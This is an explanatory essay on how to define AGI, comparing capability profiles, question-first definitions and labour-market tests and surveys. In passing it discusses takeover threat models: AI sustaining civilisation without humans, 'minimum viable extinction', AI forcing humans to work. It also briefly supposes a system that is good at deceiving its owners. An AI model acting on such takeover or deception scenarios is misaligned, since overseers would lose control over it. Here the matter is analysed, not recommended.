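Training for a test can be fair when the test measures the ability itself. If a company trains a system to remember its users' instructions for months, and it then does so for new users, the system has acquired the ability. The same is true of a robot that practises in thousands of kitchens and then makes coffee in an unfamiliar one. Training is a problem when the test is a proxy, such as puzzles meant to show how a system would reason about a contract or an illness.

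### What a profile shows

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score could be misleading and recommend publishing the score for each domain. Buyers can then see GPT-5's weak memory storage, which hardly matters for translating letters but matters a great deal for a tutor that must follow a child's progress for a year. Readers can also apply their own weights, or set a minimum score for each domain, and see whether the verdict changes.

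A profile still depends on what counts as having an ability. Suppose an assistant saves your shopping list in a note and looks it up the next day. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and accept that the result depends partly on the harness. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for some workarounds, such as using a very long prompt in place of lasting memory. They argue that this fails when a task requires weeks of accumulated information. People write shopping lists too, so using the note should count as success on the shopping task. An examiner could test whether such notes amount to memory more broadly by giving the assistant changing instructions over a month and checking which ones it follows.

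A profile can't reveal a weakness in an ability that its designers left out. Clerk, for example, can't reliably identify the gaps in its own knowledge. Burnell and colleagues would test for this directly under metacognition, but the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues has no separate domain for metacognition. Under that definition, Clerk might lose a few points for inventing facts, and a reader could easily miss the cause.

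Separate scores can also miss a failure to use several abilities together. For example, a robot could do well on separate tests of vision, planning and memory but be unable to find the coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Burnell and colleagues include problem solving and social cognition partly for this reason, and they recommend testing any system on the actual work it will do.

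## The argument for choosing the question before the definition

A school can reject GPT-5 as a tutor because of its weak long-term memory without deciding whether it is AGI. Some people think that most of those who ask about AGI also have a narrower question, about jobs, weapons or the danger of losing control of machines. On this view, a definition of AGI helps them only if it marks the point that matters for that question. A definition chosen to do this is a question-first definition.

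### The argument in four steps

1. A threshold matters because of what follows from crossing it.
2. Different consequences depend on different properties of a system, and on its surroundings.
3. No single threshold of intelligence lines up with all of these consequences.
4. So people should choose a question first and build the definition for it.

The first premise, that a threshold should mark a point where something important changes, is familiar from other fields. People in a river town watch the four-metre mark because the water reaches their cellars at that height. If the lowest cellar were at six metres, they would have no reason to mark four.

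The premise about surroundings is easier to overlook. *Moving Goalposts*, an online essay on the changing meaning of AI terms, asked readers to invent milestones that machines had definitely not reached. One reader suggested "Money Printing Intelligence", an AI that would successfully make money when anybody told it to in plain language. Another replied that such systems would soon use up the easy profits. An unchanged system could therefore meet this definition one year and fail it the next.

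An intelligence threshold matches a consequence only if every system above the threshold has that consequence and no system below it does. Systems that break this rule are easy to imagine if we compare Clerk, the imaginary office system, with a codebreaking program that can read any encrypted military message but do nothing else, and with a machine that has all the abilities of an ordinary adult but costs $10,000 an hour to run.

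| System | As general as a person? | Threatens office jobs? | Upsets the military balance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | No, it learns too slowly | Yes | Perhaps |
| Codebreaker | No | No | Yes |
| Costly machine | Yes | No | Probably not |

Of the three machines, the one that is as general as a person has the least effect. A government that waited for AGI before it acted would miss the other two. But imaginary systems can only show that a machine could cross one threshold without crossing another. Much of the disagreement about the argument is over whether this happens in systems that companies actually build, which is an empirical question.

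A commenter on *Moving Goalposts* reasons similarly, replacing AGI and superintelligence with two thresholds, each tied to a consequence and defined without reference to general intelligence. A "drop in remote worker" can do the job of a large share of remote workers with no more supervision than a human contractor would need, which would be enough to severely disrupt the economy. "Minimum viable extinction" is the ability to destroy humanity, whether or not the system itself would survive. The commenter cares about this threshold because a serious failure to give such a system the right goals would leave no second chance.

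*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* explains that Rudolf Carnap called this kind of repair "explication", which means replacing a defective everyday concept with a more precise one that suits a purpose. Physicists did this when they replaced "warm" with temperature. One temperature scale happened to serve cooks, doctors and engineers, but people who want to choose the question before the definition doubt that any scale of intelligence will serve such different users.

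### Milestones in place of the word

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks "AGI" used to be a useful term but no longer is. She compares it to a cloud, which looks like a single thing from far away. In the early 2000s, AI was so far from meeting any definition of AGI that people could use the term loosely and still be understood. Today's systems are inside the cloud, because they satisfy some definitions and fall well short of others. Of three people discussing AGI now, one might mean a 2025 chatbot with a web browser, another an AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third a machine that works exactly like a brain.

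Toner suggests that anyone who predicts a great change should name the milestone that would cause it. Full automation of AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. AI as adaptable as people could cause huge and permanent job losses. AI that could produce its own energy and chips could survive without us, and if AI were conscious, we ought to treat it differently. A company could fully automate AI research with a system that isn't conscious and still needs people to repair power lines.

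Each of these pairs contains a prediction as well as a definition. AI as adaptable as people would not take many jobs if it cost as much as the machine in the table. In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, the computer scientist Julian Togelius (2025) objects that the term "AGI" hides such predictions. When people hear a date for AGI, they tend to imagine different rules before and after it. Togelius thinks anyone who believes in such a break should argue for it separately.

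He wants people to replace "AGI" with a more precise term every time they use it in an argument, and he warns that this may narrow what they can claim. Suppose somebody says that AGI will arrive by 2030 and cure most diseases. A more precise claim might be that by 2030 a system will propose better drugs than chemists do. That is easier to believe, but it doesn't imply that most diseases will be cured, because somebody still has to test the drugs on patients for years.

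Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI development, is the most direct in accepting that the question should come before the definition. She writes that people want to forecast "different milestones for different purposes". Her purpose is to judge whether AI could take over the world, so she tracks whether AI systems could sustain themselves without humans. She doesn't think AGI has arrived, but she says that isn't the most interesting thing to argue about. She thinks phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks" mean very different things to different people, and that the most reliable way to specify an extreme ability is to describe in detail the consequences that made it worth forecasting.

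### Whether there is a milestone at all

Some researchers go further than Toner and deny that AGI is a milestone at all. They regard AI as a "normal technology". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) describes this camp as expecting major effects but rejecting extreme predictions. This camp contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first explosion left no witness in doubt that it worked and whose use changed world politics almost at once. A company that declared AGI could point to no such event, and very little would happen the next day. Other businesses would still have to design products, train their staff and reorganise their work, a process that took decades with electricity. On this view, people can tell that a system has transformed the world only after it has done so.

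This is a good objection to the idea that declaring AGI would change the economy overnight. It also matters for question-first definitions, because a definition that describes only the system may be a poor guide to the system's effects. Answering a question about the economy would then require measuring something outside the system, such as the share of firms that have handed a whole job to a machine.

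But consequences differ in how many people must act to bring them about. Millions of employers have to change their habits before AI can transform office work, while a company can decide on its own to automate its research. Cotra doubts that anything would delay widespread adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the systems were good enough. A government also can't wait to see the consequences if it has to decide on safeguards beforehand, so it needs an early sign, even an unreliable one.

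### One goal for the field or several

People use AGI as a goal for research as well as a threshold. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that it is a poor goal. Researchers assume that others who use the term have the same aim. Because the aim is vague, almost any result can count as progress towards it, and claims of progress that no result could refute are poor science. Incentives or luck can also make a goal popular when it has little scientific or social merit, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give OpenAI's economic definition as an example.

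Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also describe a habit they call "generality debt". Programmers speak of technical debt when they use a shortcut that will need more work to fix later. Similarly, people who count on a system being general can put off deciding what it is for. The word "general" is itself unclear. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find eight meanings of it in machine learning, including the number of tasks a system can do, whether it has seen similar data before, and whether its performance surprises people.

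They recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. If the field needs a single goal, they propose that it be to support and benefit human beings. Few people would oppose that goal, but it would rarely help anyone choose between two projects, which is a reason to prefer specific goals.

Vague ambition has some merit in research, though. Engineers trained language models to predict text, and the models turned out to be able to translate, write programs and explain contracts. A field that funded only specific goals might have built a better translator without discovering the other abilities. Breadth can be a good goal even if nobody can say when a system has enough of it.

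Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, also reject AGI as the field's goal but want to replace it with another single goal, which they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. They define it as intelligence that "can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do". It should also fill gaps where humans have no ability. Like Chollet, they emphasize how quickly a system learns, but they set the target above the human level and include only tasks that matter.

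Goldfeder and colleagues begin their case against AGI by claiming that humans aren't general. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player ever, yet he loses to programs that aren't very hard to write, so they say he is good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Elon Musk objected that an earlier version of this argument confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited amounts of all three, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

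Goldfeder and colleagues are right about the sliver, but "general" rarely means "unlimited". A general hospital, for example, doesn't treat animals. They say a useful definition must be internally consistent, and they take this to mean that a definition of general intelligence must be general without restriction. They reject Chollet's definition largely because he admits that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense". To the objection that this is a quarrel about words, they reply that researchers who mistake humans for the model of generality will waste their efforts on imitating them. That is a fair worry about research, but it doesn't show that Chollet's definition contradicts itself.

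They also require a definition to be feasible, and here they rely on the "no free lunch" theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems. For example, if a program gets the first two digits of a three-digit string of zeros and ones and has to predict the third, any rule it follows will be right on exactly four of the eight possible strings. It can do better only if some strings are more common than others.

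Some patterns are far more common than others in the real world, so the theorem doesn't prevent a system from being good at the problems people meet. It also doesn't refute Legg and Hutter's definition, which Goldfeder and colleagues call infeasible because it covers every computable environment. Legg and Hutter's formula gives simpler environments more weight and grades systems without requiring them to succeed in every one. Goldfeder and colleagues add that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each task if it divided that energy among infinitely many, but tasks share skills. A child who learns to read, for example, doesn't have to learn again for recipes, contracts and road signs.

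Goldfeder and colleagues' last requirement is that people can assess whether a system meets the definition. They say OpenAI's charter fails this requirement because an examiner would have to test a system on an ever-growing set of tasks. But their own definition covers "anything important", which is also an ever-growing set. They can reply that they would measure the speed of learning, but an examiner would still have to choose which tasks the system must learn and how to weigh a fast result on one against a slow result on another. What counts as important also depends on who is asking. An army general and a hospital manager would list different tasks, and a definition that served both would need a separate list for each.

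### People who want to understand intelligence

The premise that thresholds matter only through their consequences is false for people who care about the category itself. Biologists don't define "mammal" by how mammals affect people. Chollet wanted to know what intelligence is before he wanted to know how it would affect wages. The essay *If Your AGI Definition Excludes Most Humans, It Sucks* judges a definition by whether most people would meet it. Abram Demski argued in *Modern Transformers are AGI, and Human-Level* (2024) that GPT-4 was already AGI, and he describes this as a narrow point about terminology. His claim could be entirely correct without implying anything about jobs or danger.

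The argument for choosing the question first is better limited to practical disputes, leaving scientists free to classify minds however they find most illuminating. It could be extended to science by counting "What do ordinary people have that Deep Blue lacked?" as a question, but every definition answers some question in that sense, so the advice would rule nothing out. The argument still applies when somebody puts a scientist's category into a law. Botanists are right to class the tomato as a fruit, and the United States Supreme Court was right to rule in 1893 that it was a vegetable for import duty, because the tariff concerned food as people buy and eat it.

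General intelligence may also fail as a scientific category. 4 gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) summarises an argument by the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who compares general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning things gave off. She says scientists now divide intelligence into separate capabilities, so researchers should study the ones that interest them. The comparison seems too strong for humans, because any theory of human intelligence has to explain why people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. Togelius replies that psychologists find a general factor by analysing tests they invented, and that other tests would give a different measure. Even if he is wrong about people, the pattern may not hold for machines.

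### Whether one ability brings the others with it

The law treats "adult" as a single category for many purposes. Someone who turns 18 in England can vote, sign contracts and serve on a jury, though these require different abilities. The category works because nearly everyone develops these abilities within the same few years. If some people could judge a trial decades before they could understand a contract, lawmakers would need a separate age for each activity.

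AGI could be a useful category in the same way, even if it caused none of the consequences directly. Suppose a single underlying ability, such as quick learning, made a system good at office work, weapons design and deceiving its owners. A test for that ability would then predict all three. Toner accepts this logic, saying that if AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, it might have met most definitions of AGI at about the same time. She thinks this hasn't happened because AI abilities are so uneven.

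The size of the gaps matters as much as their existence. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across valuable kinds of work. Suppose a system can handle tasks a thousand times longer in one field than in another, and that both horizons double every 3.6 months, the rate that Faisal gives for recent models. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, so the weaker field is three years behind:

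delay = 3.6 months × log₂(1,000) ≈ 36 months

A three-year gap matters little to someone planning a pension scheme for 2060, who could reasonably use one word for everything in that period, but a great deal to a minister deciding this year which industry needs help first. The calculation assumes equal growth in both fields, and the gap would be longer if the weaker one were improving more slowly. Some forecasters expect the milestones to arrive close together, with machines fully automating AI research and then, a few months to four years later, overtaking people at everything. If those forecasters are right, a coarse category will be good enough for distant planning but too coarse for most decisions made before then.

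Another way to defend the category is to define AGI by a property that many of the consequences depend on. One reply to Demski was that "AGI" should mean the point at which technology advances at the speed of AI rather than of people. A commenter on *The Three AI Pills* similarly defines AGI as the ability to make unbounded technological progress without needing humanity any further, and puts the chance of reaching it by 2032 to 2035 at 80 to 90 per cent. The commenter argues that this ability is a precondition for many kinds of takeover, because AI systems that could not maintain and develop a civilisation could not keep one after taking it over. There are exceptions, since AI systems could force humans to do the work, or destroy humanity and then fall into ruin themselves.

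This is probably the best candidate for a single threshold, but it supports the question-first argument more than it refutes it, because the commenter chose the threshold for its consequences. It suits questions about takeover and the long-term future, but it is almost useless to an office worker worried about her job, because a system like Clerk could take that job without ever inventing anything. It is also very hard to test, because "unbounded" progress means progress that never permanently stalls, and no trial, however long, can establish that. An examiner would have to settle for something narrower, such as whether a system could design and train its own successor without help.

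### What a shared word is good for

Separate definitions have drawbacks. A lawmaker can follow one debate about AGI more easily than twenty debates about twenty milestones, and people who disagree about details may still need to act together. A vague word can help them agree on a general direction while the thing it describes is far away, and it can bring people with different worries to the same meeting. Toner accepts this up to a point. She says vagueness is even an advantage in "AGI-pilled", slang for believing that very powerful AI is coming soon, because the term describes an attitude.

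People need a more specific goal than "AGI" as the technology gets closer. If Toner is right that AI is already within the vague range of capabilities the term covers, people who agree to "prepare for AGI" may find that some of them have prepared for unemployment and others for war. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that disagreement about a word can be useful, as when disputes over what privacy means let the concept adapt to new technology. They would treat disputes over AGI as a sign that people have conflicting values. A shared word can help people discuss those conflicts even if they disagree about its meaning, but a contract or a regulation needs something more definite.

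If people keep the word, it isn't clear who should decide what it means. Demski would leave that to AI researchers. A commenter on *Moving Goalposts* says that terms such as superintelligence were invented to describe the danger of machines that can outsmart us, and that using them for anything weaker would be harmful. Each has a legitimate use in mind, and neither can stop the other from using the word differently. The commenter also holds that words mean what people mean by them. If so, the purpose a term was invented for can't settle what it means now.

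Toner suggests "superintelligence" for people who only want to say that AI still has a long way to go. She thinks the idea is as vague as AGI but still far enough off to be useful. That may not be true for long, since *Moving Goalposts* claims that a weak form of superintelligence has basically arrived because current models know and can do more than almost any one person. A more lasting solution would be to keep "AGI" as a broad subject heading, like "Health" in a library, and to choose a definition that fits the specific question whenever something depends on the answer.

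### Choosing a question for its answer

Choosing the question before the definition doesn't prevent rigging, because someone who can't manipulate the definition may still be able to choose the question. Suppose a regulator asks whether Clerk is advanced enough to need a licence, and Clerk's makers propose to settle this by asking whether it could survive without humans, which it obviously couldn't. With investors, they ask whether it can do most office work, and it obviously can. Both definitions might be excellent for their own questions, and both answers could be true, but the makers would still have rigged the outcome by choosing which question each audience heard.

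*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that whoever defines AGI also decides when people can say it has arrived, which can move share prices and trigger regulation. It proposes auditing every definition by asking who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check that result, and who may revise the definition. It is sensible to ask the same things about the choice of question. A definition isn't false just because an interested party wrote it, but people who have to live with the verdict should be able to propose their own questions. The regulator, for example, could insist on asking what Clerk would do to the companies that use it.

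It helps when people state their purpose. Cotra says her professional interest is in takeover, so a reader who cares more about wages knows that her milestone isn't meant for that. It also helps to publish the questions before anyone tests the system, and then to report the answers to all of them.

An honest definition can still mislead if people ignore the question it was meant to answer. Readers did this when they treated the profit condition in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft as an account of what intelligence is.

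### What a question-first definition must state

A definition of this kind has to state five things. Suppose a university wants to know whether it can still judge students by essays they write at home.

| What to state | The university's answer |
|---|---|
| The question | Do home-written essays still show what students can do? |
| The property that bears on it | Whether a system that students can easily afford writes essays good enough to pass |
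| The measure | The share of the system's essays that pass when markers receive them mixed with students' own |
| The threshold | One in five |
| The decision that would change | Whether to replace the essays with supervised exams |

The property includes the price, because the essays would stay as informative as before if no student could afford the system, however brilliant it was. It leaves out nearly everything else on the usual lists, such as whether the system can learn a card game or remember last week, because those abilities don't matter to the university.

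The decision supplies the reason for the threshold. Let *c* be the extra cost per student of a supervised exam, and *h* the harm of one undeserved pass, which the university has to express in money. Let *u* be the share of students who would fail on their own work and would hand in the system's instead, and *s* the share of the system's essays that pass. The expected harm per student from keeping the essays is *u* × *s* × *h*, so the university should switch to exams when

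s > c / (u × h)

If an exam costs an extra £20 per student, one student in ten would cheat in this way, and an undeserved pass does £1,000 of harm, the threshold pass rate is 20 / (0.1 × 1,000) = 0.2, or 20 per cent. If the harm is only £500, the threshold is 40 per cent. People can argue openly about the harm, but if 85 per cent of the system's essays pass, they don't need to, because the decision is the same at either threshold.

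Few of the AGI thresholds discussed so far have a reason of this kind. An examiner who requires a system to do 137 jobs out of 200 can't work out how bad a wrong verdict would be, because she hasn't said how anyone will use the verdict.

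## A definition for questions about labour

A university can work out from the cost of its exams when AI should change its policy. A government that wants to predict how AI will affect jobs has a harder calculation. Suppose a labour minister is worried about the 6,000 call-centre workers in her region. She needs to know whether a system can do their whole job, and what it costs, including the cost of checking its work. She also has to estimate how quickly employers will adopt it, and whether people who lose their jobs can move to work the system can't do.

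She wouldn't learn any of this from a verdict that AGI has arrived. But several definitions of AGI are about paid work, and each supplies part of what she needs.

### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", in a passage that Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes at length. AI programs pass if they can do the jobs people ordinarily do, and researchers measure progress by the fraction of those jobs machines can do acceptably. His sample of jobs included receptionist, financial examiner, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. He expected colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate them all, and his reply was, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

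The fraction makes this a good labour standard, because a minister can use it whether machines do 10 per cent of jobs or all of them. "Acceptably" is also about the right level, since an employer doesn't need a machine that beats the best receptionist in the country. And the list includes physical work, which many later definitions leave out.

Nilsson also wanted systems that could learn any job, rather than a separate program for each. This difference affects what people can do after losing their jobs. If a specialised program replaces a receptionist, she can look for work that the program can't do, but a system able to learn thousands of jobs might learn her new job too. The fraction of jobs that machines can do therefore helps to predict how many people will lose work, and the speed at which machines learn new jobs helps to predict how many will find other work. Clerk, the imaginary office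 system, could take many desk jobs, but people could move into new kinds of office work while its makers retrained it.

Foresight Institute makes a more hopeful argument, based on the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage. Even if machines are better than people at everything, both can gain from trade as long as their relative strengths differ. Suppose a machine can write 20 letters or pack 10 boxes in an hour, and a person can write 1 letter or pack 5 boxes. In the time it takes to pack one box, the machine could write two letters, but the person could write only a fifth of a letter, so it makes sense for the person to pack.

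The law doesn't guarantee a living wage, though, and the argument is much less reassuring when machines aren't scarce. If anyone can rent another machine for £2 an hour and it packs ten boxes in that time, each box costs 20p to pack. A person who packs five boxes an hour then can't earn more than £1 an hour.

### Replacing half of all jobs

Under a related proposal, a system is AGI once it can replace people in more than half of all jobs. Its defender reasons that an average person can do an average number of jobs after some training, so an AGI should be able to do the same. But no single human could do half of all jobs, so the proposal fails as a test of human-level intelligence.

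The objection does not apply when the definition is used as a labour standard. If machines could do half of all jobs, the people in those jobs would be in the same position whether or not any one human could match the machines. The same would be true if 500 narrow programs shared the work.

The proposal has other faults as a labour standard. The threshold of one half is arbitrary, and a government would face an emergency if machines took even a quarter of all jobs within a few years. "Can replace" also leaves out how much the system would cost to use. A stricter variant requires a system to replace people in all jobs cost-effectively. Including cost is an improvement, but a minister who waited until machines could replace people in every job would act far too late.

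### OpenAI's charter as a labour standard

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether a system qualifies can depend on whether one measures "most" work by wages or by hours, and the right measure depends on the question one wants to answer. A minister who fears unemployment should count workers or hours, while a treasury that relies on income tax should count wages.

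"Outperform" is the wrong comparison for questions about labour, because whether a system replaces staff depends on its cost as well as its performance. A system that does slightly worse than the staff at a twentieth of the cost may well replace them, and one that does better at ten times the cost probably won't. The most useful part of the definition is "highly autonomous", because a system that needs constant supervision saves much less labour.

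METR's *AGI* reserves the term for AI that can take over nearly all work that doesn't require a body, and do it at an expert's level, including projects that last for months. This definition is more specific about the length of the work and explicitly excludes manual jobs. But METR says such a system may or may not lower wages or cause mass unemployment, depending on how fast it arrives, how readily employers adopt it and what the law allows.

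### A trial as a remote worker

The AI researcher Andrew Ng proposes a "Turing-AGI test" in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). The candidate, a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work for the candidate. For example, the judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls with ongoing feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

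Ng keeps the tasks secret until the test because developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any published set of questions. He says he would be pleased if every system failed, because he thinks talk of AGI misleads students about which subjects to study and executives about where to invest. His preference is a reason to examine the test carefully, but he states the pass condition in advance and says he would welcome a system that met it.

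For the call-centre minister, this is the best of the tests so far. It covers a whole job, including the training, and it would show how the system copes when a caller is angry or a supervisor corrects it. But a trial of a few days can't show whether the system still follows that correction six months later. A pass at one job is also weak evidence about others, so a national government would need trials in many jobs, chosen in proportion to the number of people who do them. The trial leaves out manual work, and Ng sets no limit on what the machine may cost.

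### Two survey questions that ought to agree

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about paid work since 2016, using two definitions that sound nearly the same. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour (FAOL) exists once "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that people could build machines to do each one better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to disregard work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. Both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

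The table shows when researchers, taken together, gave each an even chance of having arrived.

| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from results that AI Impacts published in September 2026, which the Hungarian news site Portfolio summarised in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) ("It isn't only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid"). About 10 per cent of invited researchers replied, and the analysis covered 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, and the answers were already more than 18 months old.

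A job is either a set of tasks or one large task, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, and the two dates should be close together. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would account for some of the gap. But respondents were told to ignore adoption in both questions, so this explanation works only if they disregarded the instruction.

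Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but they note that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The questions about full automation also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. This order seems likely to matter, because someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for automating all jobs. AI Impacts could check by asking some respondents about full automation first.

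Other changes in the question also moved the answers. In 2023, people put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away when they gave a year for each of several probabilities, but 34 years away when they gave a probability for each of several years. A separate survey in 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), asked when machines would collectively be able to do "almost all economically relevant tasks". Its even-chance date was 2060, close to the HLMI dates of that period and far from those for full automation. Whether a question says "tasks" or "occupations", along with the questions around it, seems to matter more than whether it says "almost all" or "every".

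Forecasts under the two definitions differ much less in the near term. In 2023 researchers gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2027 and full automation a 10 per cent chance by 2037. A government that prepares for one-in-ten risks would therefore get dates only ten years apart.

Neither date helps much in predicting unemployment, because both depend on the last task or the last job. A graded question is better. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey that asked people at three AI conferences what share of the tasks humans are paid to do could feasibly be automated. The median answers were 21.5 per cent at the time, 40 per cent in five years and 60 per cent in ten. Respondents gave an even chance of reaching 90 per cent in 25 years and 99 per cent in 50. On these estimates, the last nine percentage points would take as long as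 the rise from 21.5 to 90 per cent, though they would affect far fewer people. These figures are opinions about what machines could do, but they at least cover the period when most of the effects on work would occur.

### Why a good score on tasks can mean a poor score on jobs

A system can do well on the separate tasks in a job and still rarely finish the job properly. Suppose a job has 20 steps, the system gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it completes the job without an error is

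0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

It therefore gets only 36 per cent of jobs completely right. To get 95 per cent of them right, it could make no more than about one mistake in every 390 steps. People make mistakes too, and a worker who gets each step right 98 per cent of the time would finish 67 per cent of these jobs without an error.

Real jobs differ from this example in ways that can help the system. Mistakes may cluster in a few jobs, as when one confusing document causes five errors in the same job. A worker can also notice an error and fix it. If the system corrected four out of five of its mistakes, its success rate would be 99 per cent per step and 82 per cent for the whole job. A trial like Ng's would directly measure the ability to correct mistakes, which a test that scores each step separately would miss.

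### What the work costs after somebody has checked it

Employers don't need a system that always succeeds. Suppose a person charges *w* to do a job. The system costs *c* per attempt and succeeds with probability *p*. A human checker costs *k* and finds every failure, and a person then redoes the failed jobs from the start. The expected cost of using the system is

c + k + (1 − p) × w

This is less than *w* when c + k < p × w. If the person charges £100, the system costs £5 and checking costs £20, using the system that succeeds 36 per cent of the time lowers the average cost to £89. An employer could therefore save money with a system that fails at nearly two-thirds of its jobs. If checking costs £40, the average rises to £109 and the employer should keep the person, even though the system's abilities are the same.

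Suppose the system improves until it succeeds 95 per cent of the time. With checking at £20, the average cost is £30, of which £25 pays for human work. Each job needs a quarter of the human labour it needed before, but the system still can't do the job unaided, so it doesn't meet the survey definition of full automation.

Whether three-quarters of the workers lose their jobs depends on how much more customers order when the price falls. If they order four times as much, there is as much human work as before. Economists often give a similar explanation for why cash machines did not eliminate bank tellers. Demand for call-centre work is unlikely to quadruple, because few people want to ring their insurer four times as often.

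### Tests that use real work

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published two large tests of AI on paid work, with very different results. For GDPval, OpenAI had professionals in 44 occupations write tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. They rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of the comparisons.

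The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animations and video games. Evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects.

Judging by GDPval alone, someone might have expected machines to take half of all professional work, while the other test alone would have made freelancers seem quite safe. A GDPval task came with the necessary background and usually required one document, whereas many of the freelance projects took people much longer, and they often involved images, sound or three-dimensional models, which language models handle less well than text. These scores are a year old and a poor guide to what current systems can do, but comparing the tests is still useful.

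GDPval is closer to OpenAI's charter and to the HLMI question, because it compares the quality of human and machine work task by task. The Remote Labor Index is closer to Nilsson's and Ng's tests, because it counts whole pieces of work that somebody would pay for. A minister should give more weight to the Remote Labor Index when she wants to know whether firms can do without freelancers, and to GDPval when she wants to know which employees will soon use AI for part of their day. Neither test covers manual work or measures how well a system would work as a colleague for a year.

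### When abilities and jobs come apart

Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the date when a capability first exists, the date when firms start using it, and the date when it measurably changes the labour market. An AI researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The delay may be shorter than it was for earlier technologies, because companies can distribute software over the internet almost at once.

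AI companies have adopted AI faster than almost anyone, so they are a natural place to look for early effects. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the code being added to the company's programs. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent work for every workday of human labour. A simple reading of these figures is that most of the programmers and researchers had become unnecessary.

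The companies' employees don't seem to expect that. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports a poll of 1,334 Anthropic staff in August 2026. They expected AI to be able to do 75 per cent of their work by 2030, yet 95 per cent of them thought the company would have more employees within a year. Writing code is only part of a programmer's job, and a growing company can use the time it saves to attempt more. OpenAI's agents also still need a good deal of help. The company estimates that they finish fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks alone. This fits the calculation above, in which an unreliable system is worth using if people can check its work cheaply.

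But NDTV reports that junior staff now make up a sharply smaller share of Anthropic's technical hires, as AI agents do more of the work, and that the company sees this as a possible early sign for other employers. A count of total staff would miss this change. Anthropic is only one company, though, and a very unusual one. Workers elsewhere in the United States expect AI to be able to do 28 per cent of their work by 2030. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26 per cent say it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59 per cent of Anthropic's staff.

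In the wider economy, it is hard to tell which job losses AI has caused. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, summarises reporting that many economists blame high interest rates for rising unemployment among graduates. They also suspect that some companies blame layoffs on AI to cover up bad management. A rise in unemployment after a new model appears is therefore weak evidence that the model caused it. Comparing jobs that are more and less exposed to AI gives better evidence, provided that interest rates don't affect the exposed jobs more.

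Economists expect employment to change slowly for some time, even if AI becomes very capable. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 forecasters with good records. In its "rapid" scenario, AI systems can complete years of research in days and act as independently as a chief executive by 2030. Such systems would meet many definitions of AGI, yet the economists expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall only from 61.9 to 59.3 per cent. This fall probably understates the job losses, because unemployment could rise a lot without affecting the figure, which still counts people who have lost their jobs and are looking for new ones.

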